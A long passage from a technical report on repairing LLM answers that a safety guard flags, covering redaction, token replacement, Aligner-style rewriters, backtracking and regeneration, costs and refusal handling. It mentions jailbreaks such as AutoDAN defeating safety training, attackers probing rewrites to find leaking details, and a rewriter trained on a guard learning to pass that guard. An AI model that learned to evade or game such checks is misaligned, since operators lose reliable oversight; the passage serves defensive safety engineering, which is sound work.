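A system can also make smaller repairs by cutting out a span or replacing only the tokens that look unsafe. A repair that is allowed to change more text can remove more kinds of harm, but it can also do more damage to text that was fine.

### Redacting a span

Redaction deletes a stretch of text or replaces it with a placeholder, and leaves the rest unchanged. Amazon Bedrock masks phone numbers this way. This method needs almost no generated tokens, and a placeholder shows the user that something is missing. Redaction suits items that have a recognisable form and are harmful by themselves, such as card numbers and passwords.

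Simple rules can also add text. Wildflare GuardRail, the system in *Bridging the Safety Gap* (2025), looks for web addresses in a finished answer and puts a warning at the top if any are malicious or unreachable. The generator can't reliably write this warning because it writes the top of the answer before the links. Since the warning comes first, the system has to hold the whole answer until it has checked the links.

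Harmful instructions have no fixed form, so a guard first has to find them. Bei and colleagues do this by hiding one span at a time:

Δ_j = e − e_(−j)

Here e is the guard's evidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer violates a policy, and e_(−j) is the evidence with span j hidden. If hiding the second sentence lowers the evidence from 0.8 to 0.3, that sentence contributes 0.5. In the paper's example, the two spans with the highest contributions both contained practical methods for hurting someone.

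Bei and colleagues use these scores to explain the guard's decisions, not to redact. Redaction based on the scores could miss a dangerous fact stated in two sentences, because hiding either one barely lowers the evidence, so both get low scores. It would also leave visible gaps in a set of instructions, and a reader could see which step to look up.

### Replacing the tokens that look unsafe

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, turned an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind into a guard called LLaDA-Guard. It hides parts of a text and measures how well it can predict them, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

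s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe". To find the tokens responsible, the guard masks each token in turn and calculates how far the score falls. If a prompt scores +2 as a whole and −1 without the word "poison", that word contributes 3. The system masks the tokens that contribute most, and the model fills the gaps on the assumption that the text is safe. The system repeats this until a judge accepts the text or the token budget runs out.

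In one example, the prompt "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". Changing three words made the prompt harmless but also changed its subject.

Lek and colleagues tested the method on three sets of prompts. For comparison, they also chose tokens by attention, a measure of how much a guard's verdict draws on each token. LLaDA-Guard filled the gaps in every case. The table shows the share of prompts that the judge accepted in the end.

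| How the system chose the tokens | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, masking each token | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), attention | 14.1% | 48.1% |

Masking helps most when the system may change only a few tokens. With the largest budget, the rate was 99% on XSTest, 55% on ToxicChat and 17% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. These figures average 57.0%, not the published 60.7%, so at least one of the four numbers is probably wrong. The differences between datasets are more informative than the average. Many XSTest prompts are a single short question that depends on one or two words, while harm in the OpenAI texts is probably more spread out.

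The test rewrote prompts, so it doesn't show how well the method repairs answers. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard 8B, judged the results and also determined when editing stopped. A "conversion" therefore means only that Qwen3Guard no longer flagged the prompt, and the question about the universe would count as a success. Lek and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

Changing a few words is riskier in an answer than in a prompt. If the system masks "ammonia" in "never mix bleach with ammonia" and fills in "water", the sentence looks harmless but is false, and the reader loses a safety warning. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) presents a guard that rewrites only the user's request, or refuses it. The generator then answers the new request from scratch, which at least avoids word-by-word edits to the answer.

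Masking every token also takes a lot of computation for long texts. By default, LLaDA-Guard averages three random maskings under each label, so one score takes six passes through the model. Ranking the tokens of a 500-token answer would take about 3,000 passes. By the estimate used earlier, that is 24,000 trillion operations, not counting the prompt. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter rewriter needs 48 trillion to read a 2,000-token prompt and the 500-token answer, then write 500 new tokens. The small edit would use about 500 times as much computation as a complete rewrite. Ranking whole sentences instead of tokens would avoid most of this.

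### Aligner, a model trained to correct others

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a separate model to correct other models' answers. They collected about 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, and left good answers unchanged. This produced about 50,000 examples, each with a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Training minimised

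L = −E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)]

where μ is the probability that Aligner gives the corrected answer after reading the question and the original. Before this, Aligner practised copying answers without changing them. The warm-up improved the final model, probably because most of a good correction consists of text from the original.

Ji and colleagues built versions of Aligner with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to 11 generators, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Aligner needs only the text of an answer, so it works with models behind an API. The next table shows the average improvement over the original answers. The figures for harmlessness and helpfulness are most likely net win rates, which the same research group defines in later work as wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons.

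| Aligner size | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Reliability, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 19.7% | 23.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| 7B | 21.2% | 26.4% | 27.6% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| 13B | 24.5% | 27.4% | 22.4% | 17.9% | 6.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a much larger gain in helpfulness, 68.9%, for the 7-billion-parameter version. That is the average gain on two tests, one of empathy and one of reasoning about dialogues. The average gain in helpfulness on the two safety datasets was 21.9%.

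Results varied widely between generators. The 7-billion-parameter version raised the harmlessness of Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, by 47.0% and 70.7% on the two datasets. For Llama 2 70B, which already had safety training, the gains were only 2.4% and 4.1%, and helpfulness on HarmfulQA fell by 6.6%.

Developers can also ask the generator to criticise and revise its own answer. For GPT-4, self-critique improved helpfulness by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for Aligner, but it improved harmlessness by only 15.3%, compared with 26.9%. For Beaver-7B, a much weaker model, self-critique reduced harmlessness by 11.6%. A separate rewriter is therefore more useful when the generator is a poor judge of its own work.

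Aligner corrects every answer, not only flagged ones, and has to write out even the parts it leaves unchanged. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) criticises Aligner for delaying the first token until the original answer is complete, and warns that it may fail on original answers unlike those in its training data.

### Rewriting one sentence at a time

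Stream Aligner reduces the delay by correcting each sentence as soon as the generator has written it. The corrected sentence replaces the original, and the generator continues from there. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original Aligner takes ten times as long as Stream Aligner to produce its first token, and that Stream Aligner's time per token is 20% lower.

The safety results are much less convincing. A 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner corrected Llama 2 70B's answers for different numbers of rounds, and GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with the originals.

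| Correction rounds | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.9% | 70.9% | 76.1% | 73.4% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 9.9% |
| Harmlessness | −30.6% | −32.7% | 9.7% | −23.1% | −12.0% | 36.0% | 22.2% |

The gains that Lou and colleagues report in their abstract, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, both come from round 7, the best round for harmlessness. In six of the seven earlier rounds (0 to 6), the corrected answers were less harmless than the originals. Lou and colleagues attribute the large swings to unstable evaluation methods, and the later fall in helpfulness to answers that had become too wordy.

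A sentence-by-sentence rewriter also has less information than one that reads the whole answer. It may polish the opening sentence of a harmful recipe because that sentence is harmless on its own.

### Correctors inside the generator

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, put the rewriter inside the generator as a set of adapters. An adapter is a small addition to a model's weights. A common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

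W = W₀ + AB

where A and B are small trainable matrices, usually with less than 1% as many parameters as the model. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes how the model processes every token, so the KV cache from the unmodified generator no longer fits, and the model has to reread the whole conversation. Campbell and colleagues use activated LoRA, which changes only the tokens after a trigger sequence. The adapter can therefore reuse the generator's cache for everything before it.

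One adapter, the router, checks whether an answer contains one of six kinds of harm, such as profanity, social bias or violence. If it does, the system activates the corrector for that kind. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer. In five-turn conversations, the time to first token stayed constant, while with ordinary LoRA it grew as the conversation got longer.

The router's F1 score was above 80%, and it generally did better than larger models that were given only instructions. The correctors, however, fixed answers only about as well as Granite models without any extra training. The system also handles only one kind of harm per answer, so an answer that is both violent and racist would go to a single corrector.

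The training data may explain part of this. For each question, Campbell and colleagues paired an unsafe answer with a separate safe answer and used the safe one as the "correction", though it often took a different approach or had different content. A corrector trained on such pairs learns to write a new safe answer, but not to preserve the harmless parts of the old one. Aligner was trained on revised answers, which teach a model more directly to preserve those parts.

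### What rewriting adds to the bill

Rewriting a 500-token answer generates up to 500 more tokens. A refusal takes a few dozen if a model writes it, and none if it is a stock message. The difference matters little if the system rewrites only flagged answers.

Suppose that prompts have 2,000 tokens, and that the rewriter and the guard cost as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku in the earlier examples. Each rewrite then costs 0.6 cents, with 0.2 cents each for reading the prompt and the flagged answer, writing the new version, and checking it. Generating a million answers at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices costs $13,500.

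| Share of answers rewritten | Extra tokens written per answer, on average | Added cost per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 0.55 | $6.60 |
| 1% | 5 | $60 |
| 10% | 50 | $600 |
| 100% | 500 | $6,000 |

The first row uses the flag rate from the earlier million-answer example, and the last row describes a system that rewrites every answer, as Aligner does. If Bei and colleagues' results hold in practice, retries add little, because their guard accepted 99.1% of answers after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three.

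An adapter inside a large generator can use more computation than a small separate rewriter. A 70-billion-parameter generator needs 70 trillion operations to write 500 tokens, even when the cache already holds the preceding text. A separate 8-billion-parameter rewriter needs 48 trillion, including the operations for reading its input. The adapter uses less computation only for prompts longer than about 3,400 tokens.

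Users whose answers are flagged notice the delay from rewriting much more than the operator notices the cost. At 80 tokens per second, with 150 ms to read the prompt and 100 ms for a check, a 500-token answer that is held until it passes the check appears after 6.5 seconds. If the guard flags it and a rewriter works at the same speed, with its output also held, the first word appears after 13 seconds. A rewriter that produces 200 tokens per second reduces this to 9.25 seconds. If the rewriter streams and a fast guard checks each ten-token chunk, the user can start reading after about 6.8 seconds. At a flag rate of 1%, the slowest rewriter adds only 65 ms to the average delay across all traffic.

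Rewriting works poorly with guards that stop an answer early. SentGuard typically stops a harmful answer after about 20 tokens, which leaves almost nothing to repair. The system could let the generator finish without showing the user the output, so that the rewriter has a complete answer, but it would then generate the tokens that early stopping would have saved. It can also go back to the last safe point and generate again from there, which needs no rewriter.

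### When the same guard checks the repair

The 99.1% acceptance rate is weak evidence of the quality of the rewrites, because Bei and colleagues also used the guard to train the rewriter. They had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model produce several versions of each answer, and trained the model on those the guard rated as clearly safe. They then trained it to prefer versions the guard accepted over versions the guard rejected. A rewriter trained this way learns what the guard accepts, including any harmful text that the guard fails to recognise.

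Two outside language models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, rated rewrites from five datasets on a scale from 1 to 4. A rewrite was "good overall" if it scored at least 3 for safety, for preserving harmless information and, where the user's request had a legitimate part, for helpfulness.

| Rewriter | Safety | Information kept | Helpfulness | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no extra training | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
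| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on GPT-4o's rewrites | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with the guard | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

The average safety score was 3.98, so at most about 1% of ratings can have been below 3. The 23% of rewrites that were not good overall therefore failed almost entirely because they lost harmless information or gave too little help. On these datasets, training against the guard seems to have made the answers safer according to the judges, not just more likely to pass the guard. But the judges looked for violations of the policies the original answer had broken, so they might have missed new problems.

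A guard can also reject a good rewrite because of the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Rewriters nearly always work with prompts that look suspicious, so a guard like Qwen3Guard would turn many acceptable rewrites into refusals.

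When the guard flags a harmless answer by mistake, the rewriter would ideally return it unchanged, but the same guard would flag the identical copy again. The rewriter therefore has to keep changing the answer until it passes, and a correct answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller might lose the dose. An operator can reduce this problem by using a stronger guard to confirm each flag before rewriting, as in a cascade, and to check the rewritten answer.

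### What a rewrite keeps, loses and adds

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define the information lost through a guard as

E[U(y) − U(y′)]

where U measures how useful an answer is, y is the original and y′ is what the user receives. A refusal loses nearly all of U(y), so a rewriter has a low bar to clear. Kuamr and colleagues, whose company sells guardrails, tested only systems that pass or block answers, so the loss from rewriting has to come from other studies.

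Bei and colleagues' score for information kept, 3.50 out of 4, is the most direct evidence that rewriting can preserve the harmless part of an answer. The score is probably too high, because judges had to give a 4 when the original contained nothing worth keeping, which is common in datasets of harmful answers. Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B, both used without extra training, kept the most information (3.67 and 3.65) but had the worst safety scores (2.92 and 2.59), presumably because they left much of the text unchanged.

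These low safety scores also show that usable harmful detail can survive a rewrite. In one example, Qwen3-4B acknowledged the possible consequences of an act of violence but left the instructions in. Win rates like those for Aligner and for Campbell and colleagues' correctors don't measure how much harmful detail remains, because an answer that drops three of five dangerous steps beats the original even though it still contains two.

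Operators can accept more leftover harm on some subjects than on others, and the threshold for stopping an unfinished answer also depends on the subject. If leaving an insult in does as much harm as a successful repair does good, rewriting is worthwhile as long as fewer than half of the rewrites fail. Instructions for making a nerve agent could do so much damage that no measured failure rate is low enough, so an immediate refusal makes more sense. Attackers could also compare many rewrites to learn which details get through, and none of these studies tested a rewriter against attackers who adapt this way.

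Factual errors have received less attention. Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and concluded that it adds no false information. That holds on average, but all three sizes of Aligner made GPT-4's answers slightly less reliable, by 0.2% to 1.2%. These drops are small enough to be noise, but one would expect them when a small model edits the work of a much better one, and today's generators are far ahead of GPT-4. TruthfulQA also doesn't cover the most likely errors, such as a wrong quantity in repaired instructions.

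None of these studies measured whether rewriting reduces refusals of harmless requests that a guard wrongly flags in ordinary traffic. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) comes closest, with a test on models that accept images. GPT-4o reviewed each finished answer once and either kept it or rewrote it as a refusal or a safer alternative. This made the answers safer than the unmodified model's. But SafeCoDe, a method that steers the generator while it writes, judged more situations correctly and rejected fewer requests on MOSSBench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

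The studies also leave open whether users can tell that a second model has changed the answer. Users can see a refusal or a placeholder, but a smooth rewrite looks like the generator's own work. Someone who asks for a summary of a violent novel may get one that leaves out the murder and never know it is missing. A short note saying that the system has changed the answer would at least make the omission visible. In Campbell and colleagues' system, the corrected answer also goes into the conversation history, so the generator treats it as its own and builds any later answers on it, including any errors the rewriter introduced.

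## Going back to the last safe point and generating again

When the guard flags an answer, the system can delete everything after the last point the guard cleared and have the generator continue differently from there, instead of refusing or rewriting the answer. If the guard last cleared the answer at token 180 and flags it at token 200, going back discards 20 tokens, while starting over discards 200.

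### The loop

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a complete version:

1. The generator writes, and a hold-back buffer hides the newest b tokens from the user.
2. After every b/2 tokens, a guard reads the prompt and the whole answer so far, including the hidden part.
3. If the guard flags the text, the system empties the buffer and removes the same b tokens from the generator's KV cache.
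4. The generator fills the buffer again, with some change that makes a safe continuation more likely.
5. The guard checks the new text. The loop repeats until the text passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

The cache entries up to the last safe point stay valid because each depends only on earlier text. Without them, a 70-billion-parameter generator would have to reprocess a 2,000-token prompt and the 180 tokens already cleared as safe. That would take about 305 trillion operations, over a hundred times the 2.8 trillion needed to generate 20 new tokens.

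The guard can also keep its cache for text it has already cleared. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) reports that this cut the time per answer from about seven seconds to under five. Generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

Hu and colleagues tested their loop on Qwen2.5-7B with prompts from BeaverTails, using a 40-token buffer and at most five attempts. The loop reduced the share of harmful answers from 12.3% to 4.5%. Users waited an average of 57 tokens per answer, or 0.7 seconds at 80 tokens per second. The initial buffer accounts for 40 of these tokens, so the other 17 are equivalent to about 0.43 retries per answer. That rate is high for a model that gave harmful answers only 12.3% of the time, so either some answers needed several retries or the guard flagged many harmless ones.

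### Choosing the restart point

The simplest rule is to return to the last check that the text passed. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025), the generator judges its own answer every 32 tokens by comparing the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmful" is more likely, the system returns to the last harmless checkpoint. This cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.5% to 5.9%. The system by Kang and colleagues goes back to the end of the last "claim", roughly a sentence.

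Guards often detect harm a little late, so it can help to go back further than the last passed check. In CARE, the guard checks every 20 tokens but each retry deletes 40, so half of the deleted text had already passed a check.

Text that passes every check can still lead to a harmful continuation. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) took 500 prompts with partial answers labelled as safe and had a model continue each one eight times. It also scored the partial answers with a probe. About 2% of the continuations turned harmful in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest-scoring group. A system with such a probe could go back to the last point where the score was low, even if later text also stayed below the flagging threshold.

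Research on mathematical reasoning suggests that the restart point can matter a lot. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes cutting failed solutions at ten points and generating 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples presented, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but beyond some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. Similarly, if a harmful answer went wrong at token 60, restarting from token 180 is unlikely to fix it.

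Short steps back also preserve openings that tend to lead to unsafe text. Suppose a generator chooses between two harmless openings, A and B, with equal probability, and 10% of continuations are safe after A, compared with 90% after B. If the system starts over after every flag, 10% of the answers that finally pass begin with A. If it returns only to the end of the opening, half of them do, because it never regenerates the opening. Answers that begin with A then need ten attempts on average to pass.

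This example contradicts a theorem in the C-SafeGen paper that going back claim by claim produces the same distribution of answers as sampling whole answers and keeping those the guard accepts. The theorem's main assumption, that an answer with an unsafe beginning is unsafe as a whole, doesn't rule out the example.

One remedy is to go back further after repeated failures. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) tests a similar rule for writing code. The system first returns to the reported error. After two failures in a row at the same place, it uses the model's uncertainty to choose another restart point. A safety system could restart from token 180 first, then from token 60, then from the beginning.

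### Changing the next attempt

After returning to token 180, the generator has the same input as before. If it always picks the most likely token, it will generate the same 20 tokens again. Random sampling avoids exact repetition, but the new version may just paraphrase the old one.

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of steering the retry. In contrastive decoding, a second model without safety training also scores each possible next token, and the system subtracts a multiple of its scores from the generator's. Using this at full strength on every token reduced harmful answers to 6.6%, but made the text so poor that it almost never won a comparison with GPT-4o's answers. When the system used it only after a flag, 4.6% of answers were harmful and the win rate was 49.6%.

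Hu and colleagues' own method prompts the generator to criticise what it has just written, starting with an apology, and puts the criticism into the empty buffer. It had the lowest rate of harmful answers, 4.5%, and a win rate of 56.0%. The system later releases that buffer, so users would presumably read an apology for text they never saw, although Hu and colleagues describe the correction as invisible to the user.

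C-SafeGen first resamples normally. If the answer makes too little progress, the system perturbs the KV cache, for example by adding random noise, to force more varied continuations.

Another option is to generate several continuations at once and drop the riskiest. The Ant Group researchers tried this on 16 partial answers that could turn out harmful or harmless, generating 24 continuations of 64 tokens for each. They completed every continuation eight times. When they removed continuations at random, about 76% of the completed answers were harmful. Removing the half with the highest probe scores reduced this to 53%. Removing 90% reduced it to 22%, but this meant discarding nearly 1,400 tokens to choose the next 64.

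Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had already turned this kind of selection into a search. Their system samples several short continuations, explores one, asks the generator whether the result is harmful, and rewinds to try again. It gives a score of +1 for "harmless" and −1 for "harmful", and next explores the continuation with the highest value of

v + c · p · √(Σn) / (1 + n)

Here v is the continuation's average score so far, p is its probability according to the generator, n is how often the search has visited it, and Σn is the total visits to all the alternatives. The constant c, set to 2, controls how strongly the search favours continuations it has rarely tried. When the search ends, the system keeps the most visited continuation and moves on.

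RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97%, but generation took about four times as long. The search runs on every answer, so most of the extra time is spent on safe traffic. Generating 500 separate answers and having the model choose the best reached only 88%. The same method did not improve LLaMA 7B, which judged harm correctly only 52% of the time and so could hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones.

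### Models trained to go back

The generator can also learn to notice its own mistakes, so that going back doesn't require a separate guard. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token, after which the software discards everything before it. The first stage of training minimised

L = −E[log P(reset, y⁺ | x, start of y⁻)] − E[log P(y⁺ | x)]

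where x is the prompt, y⁺ a safe answer and y⁻ a harmful one. The model learns to reset after a harmful beginning, but not to write the beginning itself. This stage had little effect, and Llama-3-8B reset only 0.2% of its answers to a set of safety prompts. A second stage trained the model to prefer a reset over continuing a harmful answer, and a finished safe answer over an unnecessary reset. The model then reset 49.9% of the time, and harmful answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets.

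Many of these resets were probably unnecessary, since only one in twenty of the comparison model's answers was harmful. On these prompts, the first useful token arrived about a second later on average, and useful output per second fell by 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the slowdown and kept safety at a similar level. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

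A reset is wasteful when one bad sentence appears late in a long answer. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained models to mark the harmful passage, repeat it word for word, write a replacement and continue. The test used 100 partial answers in which an attacker had written a harmless opening and the start of a harmful passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases without either method, 45% with resets and 9% with BSAFE.

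BSAFE left scores on mathematics tests almost unchanged, but a follow-up found a serious loss of quality in chat answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data with the ordinary version, and the BSAFE model's answers won only 28.2% of the time. They raised the win rate to 49.4% by building the training data from good answers that the model itself had written. They inserted harmful passages into these answers and used the original text as the correct continuation.

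The new version also doesn't repeat the harmful passage. The model writes one special token for the type of harm and another for the number of tokens to delete, which saves an average of 73 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE. Reinforcement learning then gives these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without going back | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
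| Deletes a harmful passage and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in place | −1 |

On harmful prompts from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, the trained models gave harmful answers 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for ordinary models. In one test, blocking the deletion command raised the rate from 1% to 18%. The model evidently still writes many harmful passages and then deletes them. This is unsurprising, because a corrected answer earns the same reward as one that never went wrong. The operator therefore needs a buffer at least as long as the longest passage the model may delete.

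Unlike CARE, this method leaves the KV cache unchanged. The software removes the passage from the user's view, but the passage stays in the generator's context. Resets work the same way, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the discarded text may help the model write a safer answer.

### How many retries are worthwhile

If each retry succeeds with probability q, the expected number of attempts is 1/q. The next table applies this to the 500-token example, assuming the classifier flags every failed retry at the same point.

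| q | Expected retries | Tokens discarded, going back | Tokens discarded, starting over | Still failing after five retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 22 | 222 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 400 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 400 | 4,000 | 77% |

At 80 tokens per second and 100 ms per check, if each retry passes with probability q = 0.5, going back delays the answer by 0.7 seconds and starting over delays it by 5.2 seconds. Starting over may have a higher q because it can avoid a bad opening. But it discards ten times as many tokens per failure, so it uses fewer tokens overall only if its q is more than ten times as high.

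The average value of q can understate how many retries are needed. Suppose half of the flagged answers have a q of 0.9 and half have a q of 0.05. The first retry then succeeds 47.5% of the time. The average number of attempts needed is 10.6, not the roughly two implied by that rate, because the difficult half need 20 each. Among answers that fail the first retry, nine in ten belong to the difficult half, so the second retry succeeds only 13% of the time. A limit of two or three retries therefore captures most of the benefit. An operator can also cap the total text generated, as the code-writing system does by allowing at most twice the maximum answer length.

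Stopping early is also safer, because each retry gives the guard another chance to miss something. Let h be the share of retries that are harmful and m the share of harmful text that the guard misses. If the guard passes all safe text and the system keeps trying until something passes, the harmful share of what it releases is

h · m / (h · m + 1 − h)

If the guard misses 5% of harmful attempts (m = 5%) and the system retries until an attempt passes, it releases harmful text in 4.8% of cases when half of the retries are harmful, and in 49% when 95% of them are. In the 95% case, a limit of five retries reduces this to 20%, a single retry reduces it to 5%, and refusing immediately reduces it to zero. Real figures may be lower, since a guard that flags one attempt will often flag a similar one.

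C-SafeGen's statistical guarantee gives an upper limit on the risk with high probability, but the risk is the score from the same guard that accepted the text, so the guarantee still doesn't cover harm that the guard fails to recognise.

### When going back is not enough

Even a full restart keeps the prompt, which can lead to another harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues attacked their Llama model with AutoDAN, which writes long jailbreak prompts automatically. The model reset 84.5% of its answers, yet 37% of the final answers were harmful. Answers without a reset can account for at most 15.5 of those 37 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the resets led to another harmful answer. When the prompt asks for something harmful, a refusal may be the only acceptable answer, and the system could give one without retrying.

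Going back further than the hold-back buffer also means retracting text the user has already seen. In the example, a 20-token buffer hides everything after token 180, so returning to token 60 removes 120 tokens from the screen. *RelayS2S* (2026) describes a spoken dialogue system, which can't retract words it has already spoken. Its prompt tells the model that the user has heard the first words and that it should correct any mistake openly as it continues.

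Reasoning that the user never sees is easier to take back. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) applies Phan and colleagues' checkpoints to this hidden reasoning, deleting a chunk whenever the model judges it harmful. *Self-ReSET* (2026) instead trains models to recover without deleting anything. During training, a streaming guard finds the point where a model's own reasoning becomes unsafe, and the model learns to continue from there to a safe answer.

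## What the user receives when a flag stands

When rewriting and regenerating fail, or the operator never tries them, the system has to show the user something other than the flagged answer. It can show a fixed refusal, cut the answer off where the guard flagged it, or give a partial answer without the dangerous details. It can also send the request to a fallback model, which is usually less capable. The table compares these options for someone who asks how to get into a locked phone.

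| Response | What the user sees | What the user may not learn | What the developer's program has to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | A stock sentence | Why the system refused | A "successful" response without an answer |
| Cut-off answer | The first steps of a method | Whether those steps are safe to use | Unfinished text, and perhaps an unfinished tool call |
| Partial answer | How to regain access with proof of purchase | What is missing | Nothing special, because it is ordinary text |
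| Fallback | A complete answer from a weaker model | How the stronger model would have answered | Two attempts, possibly two charges, and a conversation with two authors |

### Refusals and cut-off answers

According to Anthropic, a program that uses its API has to handle classifier blocks, refusals that Claude writes itself, and the error code returned when an input or copyright check fails.

Developers can easily overlook a classifier's block because it arrives with HTTP status code 200, which means success. A company that monitors only its error rate could block customers' requests for weeks without noticing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* therefore recommends logging every refusal as a separate event.

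As of May 2026, Anthropic supplied no message for the user, so developers had to write their own. The response now includes a category and a short explanation, but both can be empty. An explanation is useful because the flagged text may not come from the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also cover memory, files, search results and text from connected services. Someone who asks for a summary of a security report might get a refusal because of a passage in the report.

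Anthropic tells developers to treat the text as incomplete and discard it if the block comes partway through an answer. Half a script can be worse than none, for instance if it deletes the old records and stops before writing the new ones. A program that has already shown the text has to retract it, which has the limits described earlier.

The customer still pays for the discarded text. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, if the prompt is 2,000 tokens long and the answer is blocked at token 200, the customer pays two cents for the prompt and one cent for the output, or three cents in total.

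If the block comes before any output, Anthropic charges for the prompt, as of September 2026, when the classifier detects biology, frontier-model development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, but not when it detects cybersecurity or general harms. Anthropic says that it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with few false positives. At two cents each, 10,000 blocked attempts would cost an attacker $200, which might discourage casual probing but not a well-funded group.

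### Partial answers and safe-completions

A partial answer is less abrupt than a refusal, and users seem to prefer it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 responses and preferred "partial compliance", which gives general information without details that someone could act on. They preferred it whether the user's motive was harmless or malicious.

The study also examined nine language models and six reward models, which score answers during training. The language models mostly refused directly or refused with an explanation, and the reward models reinforced this. Telling the language models why the user was asking changed their responses a great deal, but not in the way users preferred.

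If people prefer the same kind of response whatever their motive, a system can choose a response without guessing the motive. But the study measured preference, not safety, and an attacker may like a partial answer because it helps a little. A reader may also mistake a partial answer for a complete one, a risk that refusals don't carry.

OpenAI trains its generators to write such answers themselves, using a method called safe-completions that it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. This works badly for a question that could come from either an engineer or an attacker, because the model must either answer both in full or refuse both. Safe-completions training evaluates the answer instead. It penalizes answers that violate the safety policy, more heavily for serious violations, and rewards safe answers more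 the more helpful they are.

The example below multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, using scores invented for the locked-phone question.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for bypassing the lock | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How to regain access through the manufacturer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training favours the third answer, and nobody has to decide whether the question itself was acceptable.

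A generator trained this way should produce fewer answers that need blocking, but the system still needs a guard because a jailbreak can defeat the training and draw out the dangerous details. Training can also fail unexpectedly, as it did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested.

The guard's task also becomes harder because the generator now discusses dangerous topics in general terms, so a dangerous topic is no longer a sign of a bad answer. The guard has to classify answers by whether they contain enough detail to act on. A guard that gives too much weight to the prompt, as Qwen3Guard did in the test by Lek and colleagues, would block many of the partial answers the generator had learned to write.

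### When a weaker model should answer

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from capabilities that only the stronger model has. If both models could give an attacker the same working instructions, passing the request on would protect nobody, so the system should refuse.

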